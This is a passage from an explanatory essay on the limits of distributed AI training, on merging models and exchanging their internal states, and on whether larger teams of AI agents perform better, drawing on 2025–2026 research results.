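The 1.8 million updates in this design have to happen one after another, because each starts from the weights the last one produced. They are the sequential part of the job in Amdahl's law. Larger batches would reduce the number of updates needed, but only up to a point. The gradient from one batch is an estimate, like the result of an opinion poll, and more text makes it more accurate. Beyond the *critical batch size*, more text barely improves the estimate, so the computers processing the extra text contribute very little.

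The critical batch size grows more slowly than the amount of training text. Epoch AI extrapolated its figure of 1.1 billion tokens from research in which the critical batch size rises roughly with the square root of the amount of text. At that rate, four times as much text allows batches twice as large, so training takes twice as many updates. If the deadline stays the same, each update has to take half as long. Bigger training runs therefore leave less time for communication in each update, which weakens Gustafson's reply that people can always give larger machines larger problems.

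Moving data also limits training inside a single data centre. To train a bigger model in the same time, engineers must divide its calculations among more chips, so each chip gets smaller pieces. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with d rows each takes about 2d³ operations, but moves only about 3d² numbers in and out of memory. Halving d therefore cuts the arithmetic to an eighth, but the data movement only to a quarter. With small enough pieces, chips spend most of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI estimates that this happens in three-month training runs above about 2 × 10²⁸ operations (a 2 followed by 28 zeros).

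Much further up is what Epoch AI calls a "latency wall". A standard rule of thumb is to train a model with N weights on 20N tokens, which takes 20N/B updates with batches of B tokens. With tensor parallelism, each update involves at least four rounds of messages per layer. If the run may last for a time T, the model has L layers and each message takes a time t, then

N ≤ T × B / (80 × L × t)

In a three-month training run with batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and 9 microseconds per message, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion weights and takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to train, no matter how many chips are added.

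Both numbers depend on assumptions. The lower one assumes chips of the H100's generation or earlier, models that use all their weights for every token, and batches that grow only with the cube root of the model's size. If batches grow as fast as another group of researchers measured, the limit rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The imagined 10-gigawatt run would use 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is above the lower limit, but it assumes faster batch growth, newer chips and a model that uses only part of its weights for each token. It also assumes that engineers have solved the communication problems within each site, so it shows only that joining the sites would add little to those problems.

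Methods such as DiLoCo avoid some of these limits because they don't synchronise the copies at every update, but they become less efficient as the number of participants grows. In the experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one participant to eight had the same effect as dividing the training work by 1.5. Epoch AI estimates naively that 10,000 participants would need six times as much computing as a single data centre to reach the same performance. This follows if each eightfold increase in participants multiplies the computing needed by 1.5, because 10,000 is about 8^4.4 and 1.5^4.4 is about 6.

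A pool of 10,000 computers would then achieve about as much as 1,700 in one place, before counting any time lost to communication or failures. Total output would still rise with every new participant, unlike in Gunther's formula, where it eventually falls. But the estimate extrapolates from results with eight participants to 10,000, and Covenant-72B never combined more than 20 updates in a round.

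### The distance to the frontier

A common estimate is that training takes 6 FLOP per token for each weight the model uses. The table uses this estimate for Covenant-72B and for Marin, an open project. Marin's largest training run began in September 2026, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The table's other figures come from Avraham and colleagues and from Epoch AI.

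| Model | Who supplied the computers | Weights | Tokens | Work (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | about 60 contributed machines at a time, plus Pluralis | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3 × 10²² |
| INTELLECT-1 | up to 14 participants at a time | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | up to 20 participants per round | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Marin | one charitable foundation | 535 billion (23 billion in use per token) | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ (planned) |
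| Grok 4 | the company xAI | not public | not public | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Covenant-72B, the largest of the three internet runs, took about a thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4, released in 2025. Companies have presumably trained larger models since. Even Marin, which depends on computing donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife, is about five times the size of Covenant-72B.

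At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest active network for training AI over the internet, which trained Covenant-72B, delivered about 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second. That was about 1/300 of what Microsoft's data centre in Atlanta could deliver. At that rate, the network would need almost 18 years to repeat Grok 4's training, even with no loss of efficiency.

Internet training had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold a year for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. But the largest internet runs of 2025 already used up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and neither Covenant-72B nor Pluralis-8B used more. Epoch AI considers much larger internet runs technically feasible. It mainly doubts that their organisers could gather enough computers this decade, though it finds projects such as Folding@home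 and Bitcoin encouraging.

The growing use of *reinforcement learning* may help pools of computers linked over the internet. A model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training then makes the successful approaches more likely. Most of the work goes into producing the attempts, which computers can do separately and with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines this way, and producing attempts took four times as much computing as updating the weights. In an evaluation that Kryś and colleagues cite, the finished model seems to have done worse than the one it started from, but they caution that the training method in general may be to blame, rather than its spread over many machines.

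Large companies can use the same methods, so Kryś and colleagues expect them to stay ahead. If a technique makes slow connections more useful, a company can apply it to its own data centres, which have more chips and faster links than any volunteer network. Google DeepMind developed DiLoCo and its successors.

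## Sharing what models have learned and what they are thinking

Averaging weight changes keeps the copies of a model identical during training, and it might also let AI systems pool what they learn afterwards. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Geoffrey Hinton argues that sharing knowledge this way gives digital minds an enormous advantage over people. Digital hardware runs the same program identically on every machine, so thousands of copies of a model can each study a different dataset and then all adopt the average of their weight changes. A brain's connections are useful only in that brain, so people have to learn by imitating one another, which Hinton calls slow and painful.

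In a podcast interview transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits. The abstract of a 2025 talk, the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, describes such copies as millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information. An English sentence carries perhaps a hundred bits, and the trillion figure may be too low, since a trillion weights stored at 16 bits each come to 16 trillion bits. But counting bits exaggerates how much the copies learn from each other, since the participants in Covenant-72B left almost all of the numbers out of their messages without obviously harming the model.

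Hinton's argument correctly describes training, because data parallelism and DiLoCo both work this way. But for the claim about linking to hold, existing systems that have had different experiences or come from different companies would also have to combine what they have learned.

### Averaging finished models

Averaging works when the copies have stayed close to the weights they started from. The effect of a small change in the weights is roughly proportional to the change, and the effects of two small changes roughly add up. If copy A has moved from the shared weights θ₀ by τ_A (tau) and copy B by τ_B, the average of the two copies is

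θ₀ + ½τ_A + ½τ_B

and it has about half of what each copy learned. That is enough if both copies learned much the same thing, since the two halves make a whole. But if a thousand copies have each learned a different fact, the average contains only a thousandth of each change, which is probably too little to recall any of them. Training avoids this problem because the copies study similar mixtures of text and repeat the exchange many times.

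Researchers who work on *model merging*, which combines the weights of finished models, therefore often add the changes instead:

merged weights = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_N)

Here λ (lambda) scales the sum. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) describes this method, called task arithmetic, and another called TIES-Merging, which deals with conflicting changes. Suppose training has changed one weight by +0.03 in the first model, +0.01 in the second and −0.02 in the third. The plain average is less than +0.01, so the changes almost cancel out. TIES-Merging discards each model's smallest changes, picks the direction with the larger total, and averages only the changes in that direction. If none of these three changes is discarded, the result is +0.02.

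Merging works most reliably with models that developers have *fine-tuned*, or trained further for some purpose, from the same base model. A developer might fine-tune a model several times with different settings and then average the resulting models instead of picking the best one. According to *Model Merging* (2026), companies often produce their best models this way.

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that even models with shared ancestry can end up so far apart that their average performs badly, if they are fine-tuned with very different learning rates (the size of each training step). Longer training can also make models harder to merge. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* cites tests on two older models, CLIP and T5, in which merging discarded difficult examples that the separate models had memorised. This is a problem for Hinton's argument, because rare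 and difficult cases are what one copy would most need from another.

### Why unrelated models don't average

Models with separate origins have a more basic problem, which a tiny network can illustrate. The network removes the sign from a number, so 3 and −3 both give 3. It has two internal units: unit 1 multiplies the input by 1, and unit 2 multiplies it by −1. Each unit outputs its result if positive and 0 otherwise, and the network adds the two outputs.

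A second network does the same job with the units in the opposite order, so unit 1 multiplies by −1 and unit 2 by 1. Both networks are always right, but averaging their weights makes both multipliers 0, so the merged network gives 0 for every input.

A layer with 1,000 units has about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ possible orders, so two training runs with different random starting weights will practically never produce the same one. Copies of one model all have the same order. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that anyone merging models from different bases must first match up the models' units.

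Such matching is possible, at least for small models. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) allowed rotations and other transformations as well as reordering, and blended separately trained GPT-2 language models with little or no loss of performance. But GPT-2 dates from 2019, and a blend that performs about as well as the two originals doesn't necessarily combine their knowledge.

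Rotations matter because a concept in a language model usually corresponds to a direction in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and two training runs can orient the same concepts differently. *Features of SAEs are universal* describes a test on nine separately trained versions of a small model. A "dictionary" for picking out concepts in one version's internal states was worse than useless on another's until a rotation lined up the two sets of states. Simple maps of this kind are already useful within a family of models. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that using a small model's dictionary as the starting point for a larger model's halves the computing needed.

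*Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested moving internal states between 12 language models from eight families. In the paper's example, one model receives the words "The capital of Germany is". The researchers rotate and rescale a second model's internal state for "France", then substitute it for the first model's state for "Germany". The answer changes from Berlin to Paris. Such transfers worked 41% of the time in the median case, compared with 55% when the researchers used the receiving model's own state for "France".

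Trask (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*, concludes that neural networks converge on the same neurons, and that companies could transplant old neurons instead of spending billions to re-create them. The experiment doesn't show this, because Cheng and colleagues moved temporary internal states, not neurons. "Paris" presumably came from the first model's own weights, so in effect they transferred the question but not the knowledge needed to answer it. How far models converge also depends on the measure. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) explains that models largely agree about which items are close to each other, but that comparisons of the overall layout give only limited support for convergence.

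### Learning from another model's answers

One model can learn from another through *distillation*, in which a developer trains it to imitate the other's outputs. The "teacher" model answers a large number of questions, and training adjusts the "student" model's weights until its answers are similar. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights, and the two models can have completely different structures.

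Distillation resembles human education and is slow for the same reason, which is that words carry little information. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, so matching one exchange of a trillion 16-bit numbers would take about a trillion tokens. The developer can speed this up by using the probabilities that the teacher assigned to every possible token, which show, for example, that "sofa" was almost as likely as "couch". But this requires access to those probabilities and, in the simplest version, two models that divide text into the same tokens. Even then, the student learns only what the teacher reveals in response to the questions it is asked.

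### Learning after release

Hinton's argument would matter most if the copies of a model kept learning while they worked. But his examples, GPT-4 and Gemini, got their broad knowledge during training. In 2026, companies still generally fix a model's weights before releasing it, so anything useful an agent discovers stays in the conversation or in notes that other agents can read as text.

A company can train the next version of a model on records of such work. The experience then reaches every copy, but after weeks or months instead of the single hour Bostrom imagined. Reinforcement learning, in which many copies contribute attempts to one set of weights, is closer to what Hinton described, but it also happens mostly before release. Leading companies disclose little about whether they internally run models that learn continually.

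Bandwidth wouldn't prevent copies of a model from sharing what they learn. A trillion 16-bit numbers take 27 minutes to send at 10 gigabits a second, even without compression. The harder problems are stopping new training from damaging old skills, protecting users' confidential data, and checking that a model is still safe after every update. The copies would also have to exchange updates fairly often, because they become harder to merge the longer they learn separately.

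### Sharing internal states between copies

Systems can also share their processing of a particular task without changing any weights. As a language model reads, it computes two lists of numbers for every token at each of its layers. The *key* determines when the token is relevant, and the *value* holds the information to pass on. Together, the stored keys and values form the *KV cache*. When the model produces a new token, each layer computes a *query*, compares it with the keys, and takes a weighted average of the values:

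result = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

The better token i's key matches the query, the larger its share aᵢ, and the shares add up to 1. Earlier text affects the next token only through this cache, so a second copy of the model that receives the cache can continue as if it had processed the text itself.

*Agent Primitives* (Jin, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) links agents this way. It appends one agent's cache to another's and adjusts the keys for each token's new position. The linked teams used about a quarter to a third of the tokens and time needed by teams that exchange text. The experiments covered only agents that run the same model, because the method requires identical weights.

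In one experiment, researchers took 100 maths problems that Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model with 8 billion weights, had solved correctly. They inserted sentences from unrelated problems into its reasoning and had a second copy continue it. With ten inserted sentences, the second copy solved 47% of the problems when it received the reasoning as text and 93% when it received the cache. The gap is puzzling because Jin and colleagues assume that receiving a cache is equivalent to reading the text behind it. The two conditions may have differed in some other way.

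### Translating between unlike models

If the models differ, somebody has to translate the cache. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, built a small neural network for this, which they call a fuser. It works as follows:

1. The sending and receiving models both read the question and build their own caches.
2. A program matches up their tokens, since the models may divide the text differently, and pairs their layers, starting from the last.
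3. For each pair of layers, the fuser combines the two caches and projects them into the receiver's format.
4. It adjusts the strength of the result to suit the input, and a gate at each layer switches the transfer on or off.
5. It adds what remains to the receiver's own cache, and the receiver writes its answer from the sum.

Fu and colleagues left both models unchanged and trained only the fuser, using 500,000 general examples. The table shows average scores on four multiple-choice tests, covering science, general knowledge and Chinese-language questions. The receiver was always Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that scored 37.0% on its own.

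| Sender | Sender alone | Receiver with sender's text | Receiver with sender's cache | Speed-up over text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 41.6% | 42.6% | 48.0% | 3.5 times |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 32.4% | 42.4% | 46.6% | 1.5 times |
| Qwen3-4B Base | 2.6% | 45.8% | 48.8% | 14.4 times |

The last sender scored so low on its own because it often didn't follow instructions. Cache transfer is faster because the sender doesn't have to write a message. On one test with the first sender, writing the message took 1.3 seconds, while fusing the caches took 0.09.

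The sender's knowledge explains only part of the gain in accuracy. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the receiver without a sender, its average accuracy rose from 37.0% to 41.5%. Using a second copy of the receiver as the sender raised it to 46.4%, and using Qwen2.5-0.5B instead added only another 1.5 points. The fuser has 478 million weights, almost as many as the receiver, so much of the improvement probably came from extra training and capacity, which the text-based pair didn't get.

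The receiver also still needed its own cache. When Fu and colleagues replaced all of it with the translated cache, the average fell to 20.7%, which is worse than guessing.

In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set a harder test, in which only the sender receives the question. They first trained a translator to reproduce the cache the receiver would have built from the question, then trained it further on maths and science problems. With Qwen3-8B as the sender, Qwen3-4B correctly answered 91.4% of a set of school maths problems and 81.6% of a harder set without reading them. When it read the problems and also received the sender's text, it scored 89.4% and 63.2%, and the exchange took about five times as much computing.

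The translator did less well on tests unlike its training problems. When both models could see the question, text did better than the translator for all six pairings of Qwen3 models on a broad knowledge test, and for five of the six on medical questions. A translator from the French model Mistral-7B to Qwen3-4B also worked. But when the receiver couldn't see the question, text did better on all three tests outside the training tasks.

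Chen and colleagues also measured how much of a cache the receiver needs, using two copies of the same model. If the receiver could see the question, 10 of the cache's 288 parts were enough for nearly full accuracy. If it couldn't, even 150 parts gave poor results. A system can therefore add to another system's own reading of a question with a small message, but needs to send far more to replace that reading.

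In the largest experiment, two senders each read one of the two documents needed to answer a question, and a third model answered it. With 8-billion-weight senders and a 4-billion-weight receiver, 56% of the answers exactly matched the reference answer when the models communicated through the translator, compared with 24% when the senders forwarded the documents as text. But a single receiver that had all the documents scored 36%. This receiver had all the information it needed, so the translator's training on this task probably accounts for part of the advantage.

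### Transfer without training

Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, does without a translator and mixes the two caches directly:

mixed cache = θ × sender's cache + (1 − θ) × receiver's cache

Here θ is a single number between 0 and 1. The two caches must have the same number of layers, the same number of key-value groups and keys of the same length. Khare tested two pairs of Qwen3 models that meet these conditions, in both directions.

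In the best case, help from Qwen3-8B raised Qwen3-4B's score on a science test from 78.0% to 86.6%. The larger model scored 85.0% alone, and the smaller one scored 83.8% with a written hint. These results use whichever θ did best on each test, which makes the method look better than it is. When the smaller model was the sender, written hints worked better on all four tests. The first word of an answer arrived up to 12 times sooner than with text, but the complete answer in that case arrived only 1.5 times sooner.

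It is surprising that mixing works at all, given what happens to the weights of unrelated models. When Khare replaced the receiver's cache completely, the two smaller models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, did no better than guessing, whichever one received the cache. But Qwen3-4B still scored 83% on one test using only Qwen3-8B's cache. These two models apparently share something that most pairs lack, perhaps because of how their developer trained them.

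Khare measured speed on a single chip, as did Fu and colleagues, so their timings don't include the time to send data over a network. Qwen3-8B's cache holds 73,728 numbers per token (36 layers × 8 groups × 128 numbers × 2, for keys and values). At 16 bits each, that is about 1.2 megabits, or roughly 70,000 times as much data as the token itself. The cache for a 1,000-token document takes 0.12 seconds to send at 10 gigabits a second, but 20 seconds over a 60-megabit home connection. Over a slow connection, it is quicker to send the document and have the other model read it.

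### Which systems can join closely

How closely two systems can join depends on their ancestry and on who controls them:

| Systems | Combining weights | Exchanging internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | Works, if they synchronise often | Works directly |
| Fine-tuned versions of one base model | Often works, with some loss | Works if the receiver recalculates the most sensitive layers |
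| Different models whose weights are available | Possible for some small models of the same design | Usually needs a translator trained for that pair |
| Models that rival companies keep private | Impossible without the companies' consent | Impossible without the companies' consent |

All of these systems can exchange text. Translators become impractical in large groups because each works in only one direction between two particular models. Ten different models would need 90 translators, and every new model would need more. Using one of the ten as a common intermediary could reduce this to 18. Cheng and colleagues found that going through a third model preserved 99% of a direct rotation's accuracy in the median case, but they moved single states, not whole caches.

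The owner of one successful model can therefore build the most closely linked group by running more copies of it. To form such a group, rival companies would have to give each other access to their models' internals, and they would still need translators. Without that access, a company can benefit from a competitor's better model only by imitating its answers or adding it to a team that communicates in text.

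## Whether a larger team of AI agents is a more capable one

AI systems that can't combine their weights or internal states can still work as a team of agents. In the simplest kind of team, the agents don't communicate at all. Each attempts the whole task separately, and the team succeeds if at least one of them does. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The team's chance of success is therefore

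1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that solves a certain problem once in a hundred attempts is of little use alone. But if 100 such agents try, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and with 500 agents the chance is above 99%.

### When one success is enough

Having many agents attempt the same problem helps only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. In mathematics, this is easy with Lean, a programming language for proofs in which a computer checks every step. If 500 agents write proofs and one passes the check, nobody has to read the other 499.

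Without such a check, the agents can vote, but the most common answer may be wrong. Suppose agents give the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. In a team of ten, at least one agent is right 97% of the time, but the larger the team, the more reliably that wrong answer wins the vote.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents attempted 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and had their proofs checked. The most capable agent, which had a more elaborate design, solved nine of them for a few hundred dollars each. A basic agent that alternated between writing proofs and checking them in Lean solved the same nine, though it cost more on the hardest ones.

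The formula is also too optimistic if some problems are much harder than others. Suppose a model always solves half the problems in a set and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is 50%, and with p = 0.5 the formula predicts that ten attempts will solve 99.9% of the problems, but they will still solve only half. Copies of one model have the same gaps in their knowledge, so extra attempts help most with problems the model already solves occasionally.

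Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues compared separate attempts with organised teams in *WybeCoder* (2026). The agents had to write short programs and prove them correct in Lean. In one arrangement, 16 agents worked separately on each problem. In the other, a program split the proof into smaller goals and gave each one to a different agent. If an agent found its goal impossible to prove, the team changed the code and kept the proofs that still applied. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

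| Model | 16 separate agents | Team of up to 128 agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.6 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6 | 57.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63.3 | 51.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.1 | 66.7 |

Three of the four models did better with separate attempts than in teams, even though the separate agents had at most 512 turns in total and the teams had up to 1,024. But most of these problems were small. On longer programs, such as sorting algorithms, the teams kept making progress over hundreds of model calls, though Gloeckle and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal.

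### Teams and single agents on the same tasks

The broadest comparison of agent teams comes from researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested five arrangements:

- *Single agent*: one agent takes every step in order and remembers all of them.
- *Independent*: several agents work in parallel without communicating, and a program joins their outputs at the end without checking them.
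- *Centralised*: a lead agent assigns work to the others, checks it and combines the results.
- *Decentralised*: all the agents discuss the task with one another and try to agree.
- *Hybrid*: a lead agent directs the others, who can also exchange some messages directly.

The latest version of the study covers 260 configurations, each combining an arrangement of agents, a model and a set of tasks. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and six sets of tasks. Teams and single agents had the same total budget, so each team member could take fewer steps than a single agent. The table shows the single agents' average score and the relative change with the best and worst kinds of team.

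| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Finding information on websites | 31.8% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| System administration | 34.4% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
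| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

In the financial tasks, one agent could read news about regulation while a second searched company filings and a third studied the effects on operations. A single agent had to do all this in sequence and ran out of steps before it had looked widely enough. Centralised teams scored 63.1%, compared with 34.9% for a single agent.

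The Minecraft tasks involved making objects from raw materials, and each step depended on the last. A single agent could look up the recipe for a stone wall, move the stone into place and make the wall in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the materials and a third to make the wall. Only the third job was necessary, since every agent could see the materials and look up the recipe instantly. The team spent much of its budget on messages about unnecessary work.

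Using a team lowered performance by 0.3% on average across all tasks and kinds of team. Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts performance from features of the model, the task and the team. It explains about 37% of the variation in configurations left out of the fitting (cross-validated R² = 0.373). An earlier version of the study, which Kim and Liu (2026) summarised on Google's research blog under the same title, had 180 configurations, four sets of tasks and an R² of 0.513. The results for financial analysis and Minecraft come from that version, and the later one retains them. The formula became less accurate when the researchers added software and system administration tasks.

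The formula is also little help in understanding teamwork. A simpler formula that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36% of the variation. The full formula adds measures of how the agents coordinated and how all these factors interact, but explains only about one percentage point more. It was better at predicting which arrangement would work best, and was right in 87% of the cases not used to fit it.

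According to the study, teams tend to stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. If so, teams should become less useful for any given task as models improve. But the office tasks don't fit this rule, since decentralised teams improved on a single agent's score of 62.9%. The term for the rule in the formula was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for having only six sets of tasks.

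#### The error figures

In the study's best-known result, Kim and Liu reported that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times, because a lead agent can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer. These figures also come from the earlier version. According to the latest version, they are estimates of how much extra work the agents' coordination failures caused, based on records of what the agents wrote. They don't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

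The effect on final results was much smaller. Single agents failed at 53.4% of the tasks, centralised teams at 53.7% and independent teams at 63.0%, or 1.18 times the rate for single agents. Error amplification had no significant effect on performance by itself once the formula included the other features of a team. Having a lead agent check the work seems to help, but centralised teams still did only about as well as a single agent.

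#### How many agents are too many

The cost of coordination rises faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues fitted this formula for the number of turns a team of n agents takes:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Doubling the number of agents roughly triples the number of turns. Ten agents would need 157 turns for work that takes a single agent about seven. The researchers conclude that, on a fixed budget, each agent in a team of more than three or four has too little left for reasoning. But they tested at most nine agents, and the performance of one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, peaked at seven agents.

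Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested discussions among one to eight copies of the same model. With larger models, accuracy often rose and then fell as the team grew, while the number of tokens grew with the square of the team's size. In abstract algebra, for example, a 72-billion-weight Qwen model scored 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. The researchers added irrelevant text to keep the length of the discussion constant, so longer reading can't explain the fall. But they used only 17 questions per subject and asked each three times, so the fall from 73% to 65% is a difference of four answers out of 51.

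*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of software development, found a similar optimum, with token use per agent lowest in teams of about eight. In larger teams, both total use and use per agent rose, as one would expect from Gunther's coherency term.

### Paying for more tokens

Companies that sell agents report larger gains, partly because they let teams of agents use more computing power. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2025, describes a research tool based on its Claude models. A lead agent plans the search and typically starts three to five subagents, which search in parallel and report back. The lead then writes the answer or orders more searches. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's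 internal research test.

One question was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The system divided the companies among its subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched for them one after another and failed.

Anthropic found that single agents used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and teams of agents about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens explained 80% of the variation in performance, and the number of tool calls and the choice of model explained another 15%. The company concluded that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens to solve the problem. It also found that moving to a newer version of Sonnet improved results more than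 doubling the older version's token budget did.

Early versions of the system wasted many tokens. Some lead agents started 50 subagents for a simple question. When subagents were given a vague instruction to study the semiconductor shortage, one investigated the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's research on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic reduced these problems by telling the lead agent to give each subagent a clear goal and boundaries, and to use only one agent for simple questions. It also warned that teams were a poor fit for tasks in which every agent needs the same information, including most programming tasks at the time.

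#### What remains at equal budgets

To separate teamwork from spending, Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela of Stanford University gave single agents and teams the same number of *thinking tokens*, the tokens a model writes while reasoning, before it answers. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), they used questions that require several facts in a row, such as the birthplace of the director of a certain film. With 500 thinking tokens, the average scores over four models and two sets of questions were:

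| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 39.0% |
| Two agents debate, a third decides | 38.0% |
| Agents take successive steps | 37.6% |
| Agents take different roles, such as sceptic | 36.5% |
| Agents take separate parts of the question | 34.2% |

These differences are small, but Tran and Kiela found that at every budget except the lowest, the single agent either did best or was statistically indistinguishable from the best arrangement. At the lowest budget, 100 tokens, teams did better on average, but the models hardly reasoned at all. Teams also did better in one test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with 500 tokens, by 66% to 60%. But Tran and Kiela found that Google's software didn't enforce the budgets evenly. A single Gemini agent tended to stop well short of its limit, while a team made several calls to the model and so produced more reasoning.

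They explain the general result with a theorem from information theory, the *data processing inequality*. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent knows about the question, and M the messages that the members of a team pass on. The messages are made from C, so

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

where I is the amount of information that one thing provides about another. A summary of a document can't reveal more about the answer than the document does. If somebody found a way of answering from the messages that beat every way of answering from C, an agent that knew C could write the same messages and then answer in that way. So at its best, the single agent can't do worse than the team.

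The theorem describes an ideal agent that makes perfect use of all the information it has. Real models often overlook facts in long or cluttered text. If three agents each read a third of a long document and extract the important parts, an agent that reads their notes may do better than one that reads the whole document, even though the notes contain less information. Tran and Kiela allow for this exception and for a second, that a team can outperform a single agent by using more computing power.

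Both exceptions probably apply to Anthropic's list of board members, because the search results would be too long for one agent to read carefully and the team spent more tokens. The first exception may also explain the gain in financial analysis that Kim and colleagues found. They matched the total budgets, but their teams took 1.6 to 6 times as many turns as single agents, so it isn't clear how equal the comparison was. None of these studies tested agents that exchange internal states instead of text, which would lose less information in their messages.

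The equal-budget comparison also leaves out time. A team may need as many tokens as a single agent, but it can write them in parallel. Anthropic reports that starting subagents and using tools in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

### How much independent evidence a team provides

A team that votes or averages its members' answers gains little if the members make the same mistakes. Statisticians measure this effect with a formula that also applies to opinion polls that interview several people from the same household. Suppose N agents each estimate a number, such as the cost of a project. Each estimate has a variance of σ² (the average squared error, if the estimates are right on average), and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ (rho). The errors are unrelated if ρ is 0, and all the agents make the same error if ρ is 1.

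The variance of the sum of the estimates has two parts. The agents' own variances contribute Nσ². Each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of agents contributes ρσ². Dividing the sum by N gives the average estimate, which divides the variance by N²:

variance of the average = σ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

If M agents made unrelated errors, the variance of their average would be σ²/M. The *effective team size* is the M for which the two variances are equal:

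effective team size = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between agents, ρ, is 0.1, ten agents are equivalent to 10/1.9, or about 5.3, independent ones. A hundred agents are equivalent to 9.2, and 10,000 to 9.99. However large the team gets, its effective size stays below 1/ρ, which is ten here. The same arithmetic limits the savings from pooling customers whose demand rises and falls together.

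Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how much evidence real teams provide. The title refers to Max Ringelmann, a French engineer who found that people pull less hard on a rope when others are pulling too. In the paper's experiments, up to 30 agents answered a question separately, then saw one another's answers and revised their own twice. On GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic problems with large numbers, the team of 30 provided as much evidence as about 1.8 independent agents, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.54 in the formula above. On multiple-choice questions, the teams provided as much as about 1.2 independent agents.

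Debate was a large part of the problem. When the agents reconsidered their answers to the arithmetic problems without seeing anyone else's, the team of 30 was worth about six independent agents. A team's effective size also kept growing, roughly with the fourth root of the number of agents. If that trend continued far beyond the tested range, 10,000 agents would be worth between 23 and 30.

These numbers measure how varied the answers were, and a team whose agents all agree has an effective size of one even if they are all right. So an effective size of 1.8 doesn't mean that the other 28 agents were useless. Individual agents did improve during the debates, but they improved almost as much when they reconsidered their answers alone. Reconsidering alone raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, and the results of debate were within three points of that. On the arithmetic problems, irrelevant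 answers to other questions helped about as much as other agents' real answers, so the agents apparently benefited from trying again rather than from what the others wrote.

Most of the models had only 7 or 8 billion weights, and the largest had 32 billion. Bertalanič and Fortuna also tested one of Google's smaller commercial models, but nothing close to the best models of 2026. Stronger models might be better at recognising which agent is right. They might also agree more often, because they would make fewer mistakes.

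### Mixing different models

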